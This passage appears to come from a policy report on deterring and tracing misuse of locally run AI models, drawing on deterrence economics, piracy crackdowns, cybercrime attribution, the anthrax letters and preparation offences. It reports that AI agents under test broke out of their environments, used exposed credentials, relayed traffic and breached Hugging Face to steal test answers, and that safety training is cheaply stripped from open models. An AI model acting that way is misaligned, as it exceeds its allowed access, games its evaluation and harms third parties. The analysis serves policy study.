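One factor is who knows more about the risk. When officials know little about how dangerous an act is, harm is useful evidence. Shavell's example is leaving a live electric wire exposed. If the state can't tell how likely anyone is to step on it, it does better to penalise causing an injury than to penalise leaving the wire exposed. Most uses of a general-purpose model are like this, since no legislator could list the dangerous ones in advance. When officials know more than users do, there is a stronger case for stepping in early, but Shavell points out that the state could instead tell people about the danger. This only helps with people who want to avoid doing harm.

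Deterrence also depends on whether the offender can pay. Shavell imagines an act that gives someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty that applies only after harm will deter this person only if they own at least 500, because 10 percent of 500 is 50. If the state instead charges everyone who commits the act its expected harm of 100, the person needs to own only 50. A small penalty for a dangerous act can therefore deter people who would otherwise have to face a ruinous penalty for harm. But Shavell's example assumes that the state always notices the act. If it noticed only one act in twenty, the person would need to own 1,000 before the penalty deterred them, twice as much as under a penalty for harm. This is a serious problem for penalizing acts that happen entirely on someone's own computer.

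Deterrence also depends on whether anyone can find the offender. Shavell thinks this helps explain why governments regulate food production and nuclear power in advance. Investigators may not be able to trace food poisoning to its source, or link a cancer to a radiation leak years earlier. The possible harm in these industries can also exceed everything the responsible company owns.

The last factor is what each method costs to run. A fence around a reservoir is cheaper than a ring of police officers. Fire regulators require hotels to install sprinklers, which an inspector can check in a single visit, but they rarely try to control whether staff leave oily rags in a cupboard, because that would require constant watching. Endpoint monitoring would also require constant watching, on a far larger scale, while testing a model once before its developer publishes it is more like a sprinkler inspection.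 Acting only after harm occurs is also cheap, because most risky behaviour never hurts anyone. Shavell guesses that courts would have at least a thousand times as many cases if they had to deal with every careless act that might cause an accident.

Shavell describes much of this reasoning as conjecture, and he doesn't think a government has to choose one method. Fire law uses inspections for the few precautions that are easy to check and lawsuits for the rest.

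### Certainty and severity

In the simple model, doubling the chance of punishment and doubling its size have the same effect. Judges and others with experience of the courts have long believed that the chance matters more. Becker says that none of the prominent theories of his time explained this belief.

Research mostly finds that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Daniel Nagin reaches this conclusion in his 2017 review, *Deterrence*. Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024) ranks likelihood first, speed second and severity last. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, warns in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) that even very harsh punishment does little to deter people who think they are unlikely to be caught. These sources are not independent, since *Five Things* summarises an earlier essay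 by Nagin and the reviews draw on many of the same studies.

Deterrence studies are hard to do well. Shavell describes two common problems. A place that jails more people may have less crime because likely offenders are locked up rather than deterred. Places with a lot of crime may also respond by raising sentences, which can make heavy sentences look ineffective. The more convincing studies look for a sudden change in one factor that wasn't a response to the crime rate.

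One of the best studies of deterrence comes from Buenos Aires. After a terrorist attack on a Jewish centre in the city in July 1994, the government posted police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky (2004) compared car thefts on guarded and unguarded blocks and found about 75 percent fewer on the guarded ones. They found no effect one or two blocks away. A thief who can see a police officer expects immediate arrest, so the study tests deterrence when thieves think they are almost certain to be caught.

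Evidence on whether more severe punishment deters is mixed. David Lee and Justin McCrary (2017) studied young offenders in Florida around their eighteenth birthdays, when the courts start to treat them as adults and the expected sentence jumps. The odds of offending fell by only about 2 percent, and their data ruled out a fall of 11 percent or more. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2007) found a larger effect from California's "three strikes" law, under which a third conviction could bring 25 years to life. Felony arrests were 17 to 20 percent lower among people with two strikes than among people who had been tried for a second strike but ended up with only one. Nagin's summary, which the National Institute of Justice reproduces, is that the effects of threatened punishment "range from none to seemingly very large."

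Carrying these results over to local AI is risky. The police officer in Buenos Aires deterred thieves by standing next to the car, and the only equivalent for a laptop in a bedroom is the monitoring that penalties are supposed to make unnecessary. The history of poisoning may be the most encouraging precedent. Shavell cites research that poisonings became less common as toxicology improved. Poisoners worked in private and nobody began monitoring them, but the threat of punishment became more credible because doctors got better at recognising poison afterwards.

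People also act on the chance of capture they perceive, which may be far from the real one. The blog Exploring the Problem Space (2022) quotes Nagin's finding that novices and people who have never offended think capture is more likely than experienced offenders do, and that getting away with an offense lowers a person's estimate of the risk. People can therefore fear a new law before anyone has been caught breaking it, but that fear may not last.

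### The file-sharing crackdowns

The campaign against illegal file-sharing is the closest large test of penalties for private digital conduct. Millions of people copied music and films on their own computers, each copy did little damage, and most of these people had no reason to expect legal action.

On 1 April 2009, Sweden made file-sharers easier to catch, at least for a while. A new law let copyright owners ask a court to make an internet provider name the customer behind an *IP address*, the number that identifies a connection. Owners needed evidence that the connection had uploaded copyrighted files or downloaded a great many. In practice this covered most file-sharers, because the popular BitTorrent system makes users upload pieces of a file while they download it. Before the law, owners could see an address but had trouble identifying the person behind it. Because the law mainly raised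 the chance of being caught, it is a useful test of whether more certain punishment deters people.

Internet traffic fell immediately, by more than 40 percent according to *Sweden* (Nordstrom, 2009), an Associated Press report from that week based on figures from Netnod, an exchange through which Swedish networks connect. *Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which had no such reform that year, to find out how much of the drop was due to the law and how long it lasted. The table shows the paper's estimates of the law's effect in each quarter.

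| 2009 | Internet traffic | Sales of CDs and other physical music | Digital music sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | −22.5% | +31% | +23% (could be chance) |
| July to September | −14.3% | +23% | +83% |
| October to December | −1.5% (could be chance) | +9% (could be chance) | +100% |

Over the first six months, Swedish internet traffic was about 18 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. If roughly half of that traffic was file-sharing, as figures from Germany suggested, file-sharing fell by more than a third. People seem to have stopped sharing files rather than just hidden their identities, since hiding wouldn't reduce traffic or lead anyone to buy more CDs. *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang 2014), the published version of the study, reports a 16 percent fall in traffic and a 36 percent rise in music sales over the six months. In both versions, the effect on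 traffic had more or less disappeared after six months.

The most likely explanation is that nobody got caught. Five audiobook publishers applied for a customer's identity on the day the law took effect, and film and music companies brought cases later that year. By October 2010 appeals had held up all these cases, no provider had handed over a name, and nobody had been convicted. Several providers, though not the largest, had also announced that they would destroy the records linking IP addresses to customers. TorrentFreak's *Anti-Piracy Law Boosted Music Sales, Plunged Internet Traffic* (2014) adds that hundreds of thousands of people took steps to get around the law. Adermon and Liang concluded that a copyright law probably needs convictions to work in the long run.

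Piracy may have recovered less than internet traffic did. Digital sales stayed high, and some of the recovery in traffic may have come from Swedes moving to legal streaming services such as Spotify. It is also hard to separate the law's effect from that of the trial of the founders of The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site based in Sweden, which ended in guilty verdicts on 17 April 2009. In any case, a convenient legal alternative may have done more than the threat of a lawsuit to keep people away from piracy.

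In 2003 the American recording industry announced that it would sue individual file-sharers, and file-sharing fell. It rose again after the industry said that only major offenders were at risk of being sued. Both changes followed announcements, which suggests that people were responding to the risk they perceived.

A 2009 French law known as HADOPI backed repeated warnings about online piracy with penalties. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, by Danaher, Smith and colleagues, compared French iTunes sales with those in other European countries and found that public awareness of the law raised French sales by 22 to 25 percent. The increase was larger for genres that people pirated more, which makes it more likely that the law was the cause. Record companies supplied the data, and in a 2012 version Danaher and colleagues disclosed that the music industry's trade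 body had paid one of them to present the results. Danaher, Smith and Telang later complained that people had read too much into the study, which tested only whether the law increased iTunes sales.

All this is fairly good evidence that the threat of punishment can change what people do on their own computers without anyone inspecting those computers. But copyright owners could monitor file-sharers themselves, because file-sharers exchange data with strangers over the internet and anyone who joins in can see their addresses. A person who runs a model offline sends no data to anyone. In the economic model in *Online Piracy and the “Longer Arm” of Enforcement*, restricting the supply of pirated goods also has better long-run effects than penalising the people who consume them. A government that accepted this reasoning for AI would focus more on the sites that distribute dangerous models than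 on the people who download them, although it could do little about copies that people already had.

### Four kinds of offender

The chance of being caught and the size of the penalty affect different people differently. For local AI, it helps to distinguish between careless people, opportunists, determined people, and people who don't care what happens to them.

*The careless* don't mean to hurt anyone. For example, someone might give a local model control of their computer and go to bed, and the model might damage a company's systems overnight. Suppose a $200 precaution would cut the chance of $100,000 of damage from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, preventing $900 of expected harm. If victims manage to hold the careless person responsible half the time, the precaution saves that person $450 on average and is worth taking. If they manage it one time in ten, it saves $90 and isn't. Careless people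 are less likely to hide, so penalties after harm should work fairly well on those with money or insurance. But people often ignore small risks, and they don't take precautions against dangers they haven't thought of.

*Opportunists* would break the law for a modest gain if it seemed safe. They include most of the Swedish file-sharers, and probably many people who would use a local model for petty fraud or to make fake sexual images of someone they know. Many have jobs and reputations to lose. If getting caught would cost someone the equivalent of $200,000, even a 1 percent chance is an expected penalty of $2,000, which outweighs a gain of $500. The model predicts that after-the-fact enforcement will deter most of this group as long as they believe the chance of getting caught is that high. The Swedish case suggests that this belief lasts only months unless prosecutors win some cases.

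*Determined* offenders, such as a professional ransomware gang, expect large gains and work to avoid capture. Suppose a gang member expects to gain $500,000 and regards the likely sentence as equivalent to losing $1 million. The police would have to catch more than half of such people to deter them. Longer sentences may partly backfire, because they make concealment more valuable. At a 10 percent chance of capture, it is worth paying up to $50,000 to halve the risk, or up to $100,000 if the sentence doubles. These offenders respond mostly to the chance of capture, which they can reduce. Some opportunists will also end up in this group, since each success makes the next offence look safer.

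*Those indifferent to their own fate* include people who expect to die in an attack. For them s is close to zero, so the expected penalty is close to zero however good the police are. Someone who wants publicity may even look forward to a trial. Shavell's theory implies that punishing people whom no available penalty could deter costs money without deterring anyone. Imprisoning attackers who survive can still prevent them from attacking again.

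Penalties could deter nearly everyone who might misuse a local model and still leave most of the danger in place. When each offender can do only a little damage, as with file-sharing, cutting the number of offenders by a third is a success. If a single offender could kill thousands of people, the same cut would achieve much less unless it included the most dangerous offenders.

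## Can the person who misused a local model be found?

The threat of punishment deters people mainly through the chance of being caught. For local AI, that chance depends on whether investigators can notice a harm, realise that somebody caused it, trace it to a machine or a place, and show who was responsible. *Attribution* means doing this to the standard that a court or a government needs. A government may blame a foreign intelligence service based on secret evidence, while a prosecutor has to convince a jury that a particular person did it.

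When a model runs locally, investigators don't have the records that a company hosting it would have kept. How much this hinders them depends on what those records would have contained and on how much other evidence the crime leaves.

### What a hosted model's records show

A company that hosts a model usually knows a customer's email address, the network addresses they connect from and, if they pay, a bank card. It also stores their prompts and the answers, at least for a while, and courts can demand them. According to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI in January 2026 to give twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it over copyright. Police can also ask the company who typed a particular prompt. Forbes reported in October 2025 that American investigators had obtained a warrant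 ordering OpenAI to identify the user behind prompts that a suspect had shared with an undercover agent.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic's November 2025 report, gives an idea of how much a host can see. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent. The operators had used its model, Claude, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few. Because Anthropic had the prompts and answers, it could estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned victims and contacted the authorities.

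Anthropic also concluded with high confidence that the operators worked for the Chinese state. Some security researchers complained that the report left out the technical details outsiders would need to check this. The report named no individuals and announced no arrests, so even with very full records, Anthropic traced the operation only to a government that was unlikely to hand anyone over.

A host can also act before anyone gets hurt. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic revealed in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company banned the accounts, reported them and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. A warning before a biological attack is probably worth more than anything investigators could recover afterwards. But closing an account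 doesn't identify its holder, who may have registered with false details.

Hosted models still account for most of the misuse on record. RUSI gives the example of a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud and to impersonate law enforcement. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had disrupted the network. If criminals like these moved to local models, the companies that host models would report less misuse even if total misuse had risen.

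### What is left when the model is local

A local model's prompts and answers stay on the user's machine, and there is no account to close. Removing the safeguards is quick and cheap. The safety group Palisade Research, cited by RUSI, stripped the safety training from a small Llama model in about five minutes for under a dollar. People can also download a model that someone else has already altered. CBS News found more than 8,000 on Hugging Face by searching a term for models with their refusals removed. Hugging Face may know which accounts or addresses downloaded them, but most people on such a long list would be curious or harmless.

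The model is only one part of most crimes. Someone who attacks a hospital's network still has to send traffic to it, often through rented servers and registered web addresses, and the companies that supply these keep records. According to American court papers, the FBI found Tyler Buchanan, a Scottish hacker, after investigators asked a domain registrar about the account that had registered web addresses for fake log-in pages. The registrar supplied a network address, and British records showed that an internet provider had leased it to Buchanan for most of 2022. This evidence would have been the same if a local model had written the fake pages.

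Payments can also be traced, and bitcoin payments leave a permanent public record. Thieves took about 120,000 bitcoins from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. Investigators followed the coins for more than five years and arrested a New York couple in February 2022, when the coins were worth billions of dollars. Tracing payments only works if someone gets paid. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who wiped Romania's entire land registry after failing to extort money from the agency that ran it. Someone who attacks out of spite or conviction may never ask for money.

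Purchase or rental records can help identify a person who used unusual equipment. Few people rent enough hardware to run a frontier open-weight model, and the rental company would have a customer record. Smaller models leave much less evidence because they can run on laptops, and a laptop purchase doesn't help police identify a suspect. The Atlantic Council reports that more than thirty laptop models due in autumn 2026 will be able to run models of roughly 120 billion parameters.

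Once the police have a suspect, a seized computer can supply much of the evidence that a host would have. Several popular programs for running local models save conversations to disk. Prosecutors already use AI conversations as evidence of a known suspect's state of mind. When they charged a man in October 2025 with starting the fire that became the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, they cited a picture of a burning forest that he had asked ChatGPT to make months earlier. A picture made on his own laptop would have been just as useful if he had kept it. But a seized computer helps only after the police have found its owner, whereas a host's records can lead them to someone they have never heard of.

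Investigators sometimes identify culprits because people involved in the crime talk. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella on salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, and made 751 people ill. Health officials investigated and blamed food handlers. About a year later, Rajneesh publicly accused former members of his circle, and investigators found a matching strain in the commune's laboratory. The plan had needed many people, and they eventually quarreled. A capable model could do some of the work that a criminal would otherwise have to give to accomplices. Fewer people would then be in a position to go to the police, which may weaken investigations more than the loss of any company's records.

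### The chance of being caught

The best-known estimate of how often cybercrime leads to enforcement action is still the one in *To Catch a Hacker* (2018), from the American think tank Third Way. It compared federal complaint figures with enforcement actions and found about three actions for every 1,000 reported incidents. Allowing for victims who never complain, it suggested a rate closer to 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. Both figures are rough, because complaints range from break-ins to ordinary online fraud and one arrest may account for hundreds of them.

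More recent figures don't allow a proper update. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, but its annual report doesn't give the share that led to an arrest. Police do report both arrests and victims for individual operations, but these cover only the cases they chose to pursue. In August 2025 Interpol announced 1,209 arrests across Africa in an operation against criminals who had targeted nearly 88,000 victims, or about one arrest for every 73 victims. The rate for all cybercrime must be a good deal lower, since most cases outside such operations led to no arrest.

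At these rates, penalties would be a weak deterrent even for opportunists, who should be the easiest to deter. The opportunist in the earlier example risks the equivalent of $200,000 for a gain of $500. The expected penalty is $600 at Third Way's 0.3 percent rate, which is barely enough, and $100 at 0.05 percent. People often overestimate the risk of being caught, so the real deterrent effect may be stronger.

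The arrest rate per incident understates a repeat offender's risk of being caught. Suppose police make three arrests for every 1,000 intrusions. If ten hackers carried out 100 intrusions each and the arrests are of different people, 30 percent of the hackers are caught. If 1,000 hackers carried out one intrusion each, 0.3 percent are caught.

Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young hackers, fits the first pattern. Prosecutors have linked Buchanan to the group. Uren reports that the US Justice Department connects it to over 100 intrusions and more than $100 million in ransom payments. Security firms thought two to four people ran most of its operations. In July 2026 British courts sentenced two leading members, aged 20 and 18, to five and a half years each for a 2024 attack on London's transport authority. Buchanan had pleaded guilty to separate charges in April, and Finnish police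 had detained another alleged member, who has since been extradited to the United States.

It took years to reach them, partly because of their age. Allison Nixon, an expert on young cybercriminals cited by Uren, says the FBI waits until suspects turn 18 because there is no federal juvenile system. She also doubts that the threat of prison means much to teenagers with no concept of the future.

Investigators caught these hackers after a long series of crimes, and each crime was another chance to find a mistake the hackers had made. Someone who misuses a local model only once gives investigators one chance, even if the harm is large.

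### Are larger harms traced more often?

Low average rates would be less worrying if police put far more effort into the worst crimes, and ordinary crime figures suggest that they do. According to the FBI, American police *cleared* about 58 percent of murders and about 14 percent of property crimes in 2023, usually by arresting and charging someone.

In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press examined the common fear that a hostile state might secretly give a terrorist group a nuclear weapon and escape retaliation because nobody could prove where it came from. They used the Global Terrorism Database's records of more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008 to check how often attackers were identified. Identification was very likely after attacks that killed many people, and the rate was 97 percent for attacks that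 killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. Lieber and Press concluded that a state sponsor would probably be found as well, since few states sponsor terrorism and few terrorist groups have more than one sponsor.

| Harm | Share traced | What counts as traced |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber incidents reported to the FBI (Third Way) | 0.3% | Enforcement action against an attacker |
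| American property crimes, 2023 (FBI) | 14% | Police arrest someone or otherwise close the case |
| American murders, 2023 (FBI) | 58% | Police arrest someone or otherwise close the case |
| Terrorist attacks killing ten or more in the US or a major ally (Lieber and Press) | 97% | Someone identifies the attackers, often as a group |

The rate rises with the harm, but some of the increase comes from how the sources define success. The terrorism database relies on public reports that name a perpetrator, a lower standard than a conviction. Naming a group is enough for a government to decide whom to bomb or sanction, which is what Lieber and Press needed for their argument about states, but it may not be enough to put anyone on trial.

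Terrorists are also unusually easy to identify. Many claim responsibility because publicity is part of their aim, and others die or get caught at the scene. Most large attacks come from organisations that intelligence agencies already watch. A loner with a local model might share none of these traits. Still, governments would make the same extra effort after a catastrophe involving AI as they do after a massacre, and they would probably keep looking for decades.

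Even when a major investigation identifies who carried out a cyberattack, the attackers may go unpunished. The WannaCry worm spread around the world in May 2017, and the NotPetya malware followed in June, causing damage that an American official later put at $10 billion. Within about eight months of each attack, the United States had publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. It later charged a North Korean programmer and six Russian military intelligence officers, but none of them was within reach of an American court, and nobody went to prison.

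Harms that look natural are even harder to trace. Officials took a year to recognise the salad-bar poisonings as a crime. Covid-19 has killed millions of people, and scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether it spread from animals or from a laboratory accident, partly because the Chinese government has withheld early data. When many people die, others will look for the cause, but they can't recover evidence that nobody collected in the first weeks.

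### The anthrax letters

The 2001 anthrax attack is the closest real case to the kind of attack people fear from AI. In September and October somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI and postal inspectors spent more than 600,000 hours on the investigation and interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses.

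Investigators concentrated for several years on the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had worked at the army's biological defence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He sued the government over leaks about him, and it settled in 2008 for about $5.8 million. By then investigators had turned to his former colleague Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the same laboratory. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no jury heard the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, declaring that he had acted alone.

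The scientific evidence in the case came from small mutations. When scientists grew spores from the letters, a few of the colonies looked unusual, and the scientists linked these colonies to particular genetic changes. The FBI then tested more than 1,000 laboratory samples of the same strain for four of these changes. Eight samples had all four, and investigators traced each of them to one flask in Ivins's care. More than a hundred people may have had access to spores from that flask, so investigators still needed conventional evidence, such as his unexplained late nights in the laboratory, to single him out.

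In 2011 a National Academies committee published a review of the science, which the FBI had requested. It agreed that the genetic results were consistent with a link between the letters and the flask, but concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It also found that the Justice Department had overstated the strength of the link. For instance, the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty.

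The strain used in the attack was rare outside laboratories, so investigators had a short list of places it could have come from and records of everyone who worked there. It still took them almost seven years to reach a suspect they thought they could charge. If local AI let people outside such laboratories do comparable work, investigators would have no such list, and biology would be harder to police. Whether current models help that much is a separate question.

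### Tracing an engineered organism

Since the anthrax case, researchers have tried to identify who made a piece of engineered DNA from its sequence. Genetic engineers reuse parts and have habits in how they join them, so a sequence may carry something like a writer's style. Most of the research uses *plasmids*, small rings of DNA that laboratories share through a non-profit repository called Addgene. Addgene records who deposited each plasmid, so a computer program can learn from thousands of labelled examples.

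Nielsen and Voigt (2018) trained a neural network on 42,364 sequences from 2,230 laboratories. The right laboratory was its first guess 48 percent of the time and among its top ten guesses 70 percent of the time. Alley and colleagues (2020) raised first-guess accuracy to about 70 percent. A public competition, whose results Crook and colleagues published in 2022, improved on earlier models by about ten percentage points.

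That is impressive with so many candidates, and a list of ten laboratories is a useful lead. The program's answer is much less useful as proof, since a program with 80% accuracy would send the police to the wrong laboratory one time in five, and Hatfill's experience shows the harm that can do. In the tests, the correct laboratory is also nearly always one that the program has seen before, which may not be true in a real investigation. The program has no examples from someone who has never deposited a plasmid. An unaltered natural pathogen has no designer's style to find, and an attacker might imitate another laboratory.

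AI may make this harder in another way. If many people used the same model to design DNA, their designs would share features typical of that model, and investigators might be able to identify the model but not the person who used it. This is speculation, since nobody seems to have tested these methods on such a case. Casper and colleagues list provenance and forensics (tools for tracing where models come from and how people use them) among the open technical problems for open-weight models.

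### The Hugging Face intrusion

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful example of what a victim can learn without help from whoever runs the model. Agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test of hacking skills. OpenAI hadn't intended this and didn't know about it, so Hugging Face at first had to investigate an unknown attacker.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack on the company run entirely by an automated system. Staff used an open-weight model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. They worked out how the intruder had entered, which credentials it had touched and which activity was a decoy. But they didn't know which model the system used, or even whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. They reported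 the attack to the police without naming a suspect.

Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company recovered these actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, a service that runs programs in isolation. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the timeline's conclusion that the agent's motive was to steal the answers to its test.

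The identification came on 20 July, a week after the last recorded action, and depended on OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, which nobody yet connected to Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face about them.

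Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after finding that the attacker had taken them. It had also found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers. From these matches, the two companies could tell that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says OpenAI had "filled in the part Hugging Face couldn't".

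A host's records help only if someone reads and understands them. OpenAI could have stopped the Hugging Face breach earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, for example, an alert led staff to agents misusing an internal server during the same kind of test, and the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop.

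If a criminal had run the same agents on private equipment, Hugging Face would still have had its own logs, the sandbox logs and the outside account, so it would probably have contained and reconstructed the attack just as well. Its staff had done most of that work before they knew who was responsible. But there would have been no alert at OpenAI, no second set of files to compare, and no company willing to admit what had happened.

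The police would have had to ask each outside service, with a court order, who had used it. The answers might have been misleading, because the agents had used other people's credentials, which had been exposed online, and had relayed traffic through someone else's application. The trail would have led first to people uninvolved in the attack, and perhaps to other countries.

Identification might still have worked. Hugging Face had found the server name independently, and an attacker at home could leak a similar clue. But the agents weren't especially careful to stay anonymous, because they were trying to pass a test. One of the people who wrote Hugging Face's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A criminal with a reason to hide would probably leave fewer clues. On balance, identification would have taken months or years instead of a week, and may well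 have failed.

For now, the hardware needed also limits the number of possible suspects. OpenAI's agents ran on its strongest models, including one it had never released, and a home computer couldn't have run anything comparable. Uren expects open-weight models to be capable of this kind of hacking soon. A well-funded gang would be able to use them for it before people with home computers could, and the police could still look for the servers it rented.

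### Whether the police have the legal powers

It isn't clear which powers British police could use in such an investigation, so RUSI wants the government to clarify them. It also wants the police, policymakers and researchers to start building working relationships, guidance and technical skills now. RUSI notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-source and commercial models to make hacking accessible to a wider range of people.

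The main statute is the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which covers interception, access to communications records and official hacking. Many of its powers work through a *telecommunications operator*, a term broad enough to cover many online services. The Act's definition of a communication includes signals between a person and a thing, so a prompt sent to a hosted model may well count. It is less clear whether the police could use these powers against a small foreign company that serves an open-weight model from rented processors, and enforcing an order abroad would be even more difficult.

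With a local model, there may be no operator to ask and nothing to intercept. The police would have to seize the computer under an ordinary search warrant or hack into it, which the Act calls *equipment interference*. A chief constable can issue a warrant for this in a serious criminal case, normally with the approval of a judicial commissioner. If a seized computer is encrypted, a separate law, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, lets the authorities demand the key. Refusing is a crime that usually carries up to two years in prison, or five in national security and child indecency cases. Someone who had planned a mass killing would have a strong reason to refuse, because even five years is much shorter than the sentence they could face if the computer held evidence of the plan.

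Equipment interference differs from endpoint monitoring because each warrant has to specify a target, and the intrusion must be shown to be necessary and proportionate. But the target can be a group of people or everyone involved in a particular operation. A warrant covering everyone who downloaded a certain model would come close to the monitoring that penalties are meant to avoid. Courts would probably find it disproportionate because many of those people would be innocent, but clearer rules could set that limit before an emergency puts pressure on it.

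## Can the law punish misuse before harm is done?

Investigators may not find the culprit, and after a mass killing even a successful investigation comes too late for the victims. Legislators can partly address this by defining the crime so that a person commits it before anyone gets hurt. The American ban on unregistered bombs works this way, and similar laws cover germs, terrorist manuals and hacking tools. The best evidence on how this approach works for local AI comes from laws against images of child sexual abuse, because people make these images with models on their own computers and courts have begun to hear the cases.

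### How the law moves the crime earlier

Most crimes require both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, according to an overview on the legal site Mondaq. Act-based offences do not require any harm, but the more innocent the act looks, the more prosecutors usually have to prove about the person's intent.

A *possession* offence punishes having a thing, such as an unregistered bomb. An *attempt* is a failed or interrupted crime that the person came fairly close to committing. English law requires an act "more than merely preparatory", and most American courts look for a "substantial step", so only reading about poisons is not an attempt. *Preparation* offences cover earlier conduct. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 makes any conduct in preparation for a terrorist act a crime if the person intends to commit one or help someone else do so, with a maximum sentence of life. Offences of *distribution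 with intent* punish people who pass on something dangerous so that others can misuse it. An example is the American ban on teaching bomb-making for use in a violent crime.

All these offences let police act before a suspect carries out a plan. Prison then stops the suspect from going through with it, which matters most for people whom no penalty would deter. The offences also let police search earlier, because a tip about an early step can justify a warrant once that step is a crime. As Shavell argued, they can deter people too poor to pay for the harm, if somebody notices the act.

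### Germs, manuals and hacking tools

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory worker with links to white supremacists, used a false laboratory letterhead to order plague bacteria by post from a supplier in Maryland. The supplier became suspicious when Harris rang to ask why the delivery was slow, and it alerted the authorities. Having plague bacteria was not a crime unless prosecutors could show that he meant to use them as a weapon, so they charged him with fraud over the order, and he got probation.

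Congress closed this gap in 2001 by adding an offense to section 175 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. The section already made it a crime to have a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. The new offense is having an agent or toxin whose type or quantity no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, so prosecutors no longer have to prove a plan to hurt anyone. The table compares this law with three British ones.

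| Law | Forbidden act | State of mind prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 175(a) | Making, acquiring or having a biological agent or toxin as a weapon | Knowledge, and the purpose of using it as a weapon | Life |
| 18 U.S.C. 175(b) | Having an agent or toxin without a reasonable peaceful purpose | Knowledge of having it | 10 years |
| Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 | Recording, possessing or viewing online information likely to be useful to a terrorist | Knowledge of what kind of information it is | 15 years |
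| Terrorism Act 2006, section 5 | Any preparation for an act of terrorism | Intent to commit terrorism or help someone do so | Life |
| Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3A | Making, supplying or obtaining a hacking tool | Intent that someone use it for a computer crime or, for suppliers, belief that someone probably will | 2 years |

Suppose someone asks a model on their laptop how to turn a bacterium into a weapon. Under section 175, the crime begins when they try to get or grow the bacterium, and the saved conversation could then help show that their purpose wasn't peaceful. In Britain the conversation itself might be a crime, because section 58 covers making a record of such information, and a program that saves conversations makes one automatically. Someone who read the answer and kept no copy might not be guilty, because the part of section 58 about viewing applies only to material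 accessed over the internet.

British judges have limited section 58 to information that by its nature is useful to terrorists and calls for an explanation, so a train timetable does not count. A general-purpose model probably doesn't either, although no court seems to have decided the point.

The Computer Misuse Act's definition of a tool covers any program or data in electronic form, which presumably includes a model's weights. A person who downloads an altered model in order to break into networks therefore commits a crime on downloading it. Proving the intention would normally take other evidence, such as messages to accomplices, and two years in prison is a light penalty compared with the profits of a ransomware gang. Prosecutors have less to prove against suppliers than they would in ordinary criminal law. Mondaq notes that American prosecutors must normally show that a helper wanted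 the crime to succeed, which is hard when a generative model has so many legitimate uses. Under section 3A of the Act, they need only show that the supplier believed the tool was likely to be used for a crime. That could catch someone who publishes a model specially trained for hacking, but it applies much less well to the developer of a general-purpose model.

### How many AI-generated abuse images are there?

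The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds images of child sexual abuse online and gets them removed, announced in October that its analysts had found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports 6,310 realistic still images in those six months, up from just over 4,500 in the whole of the previous year.

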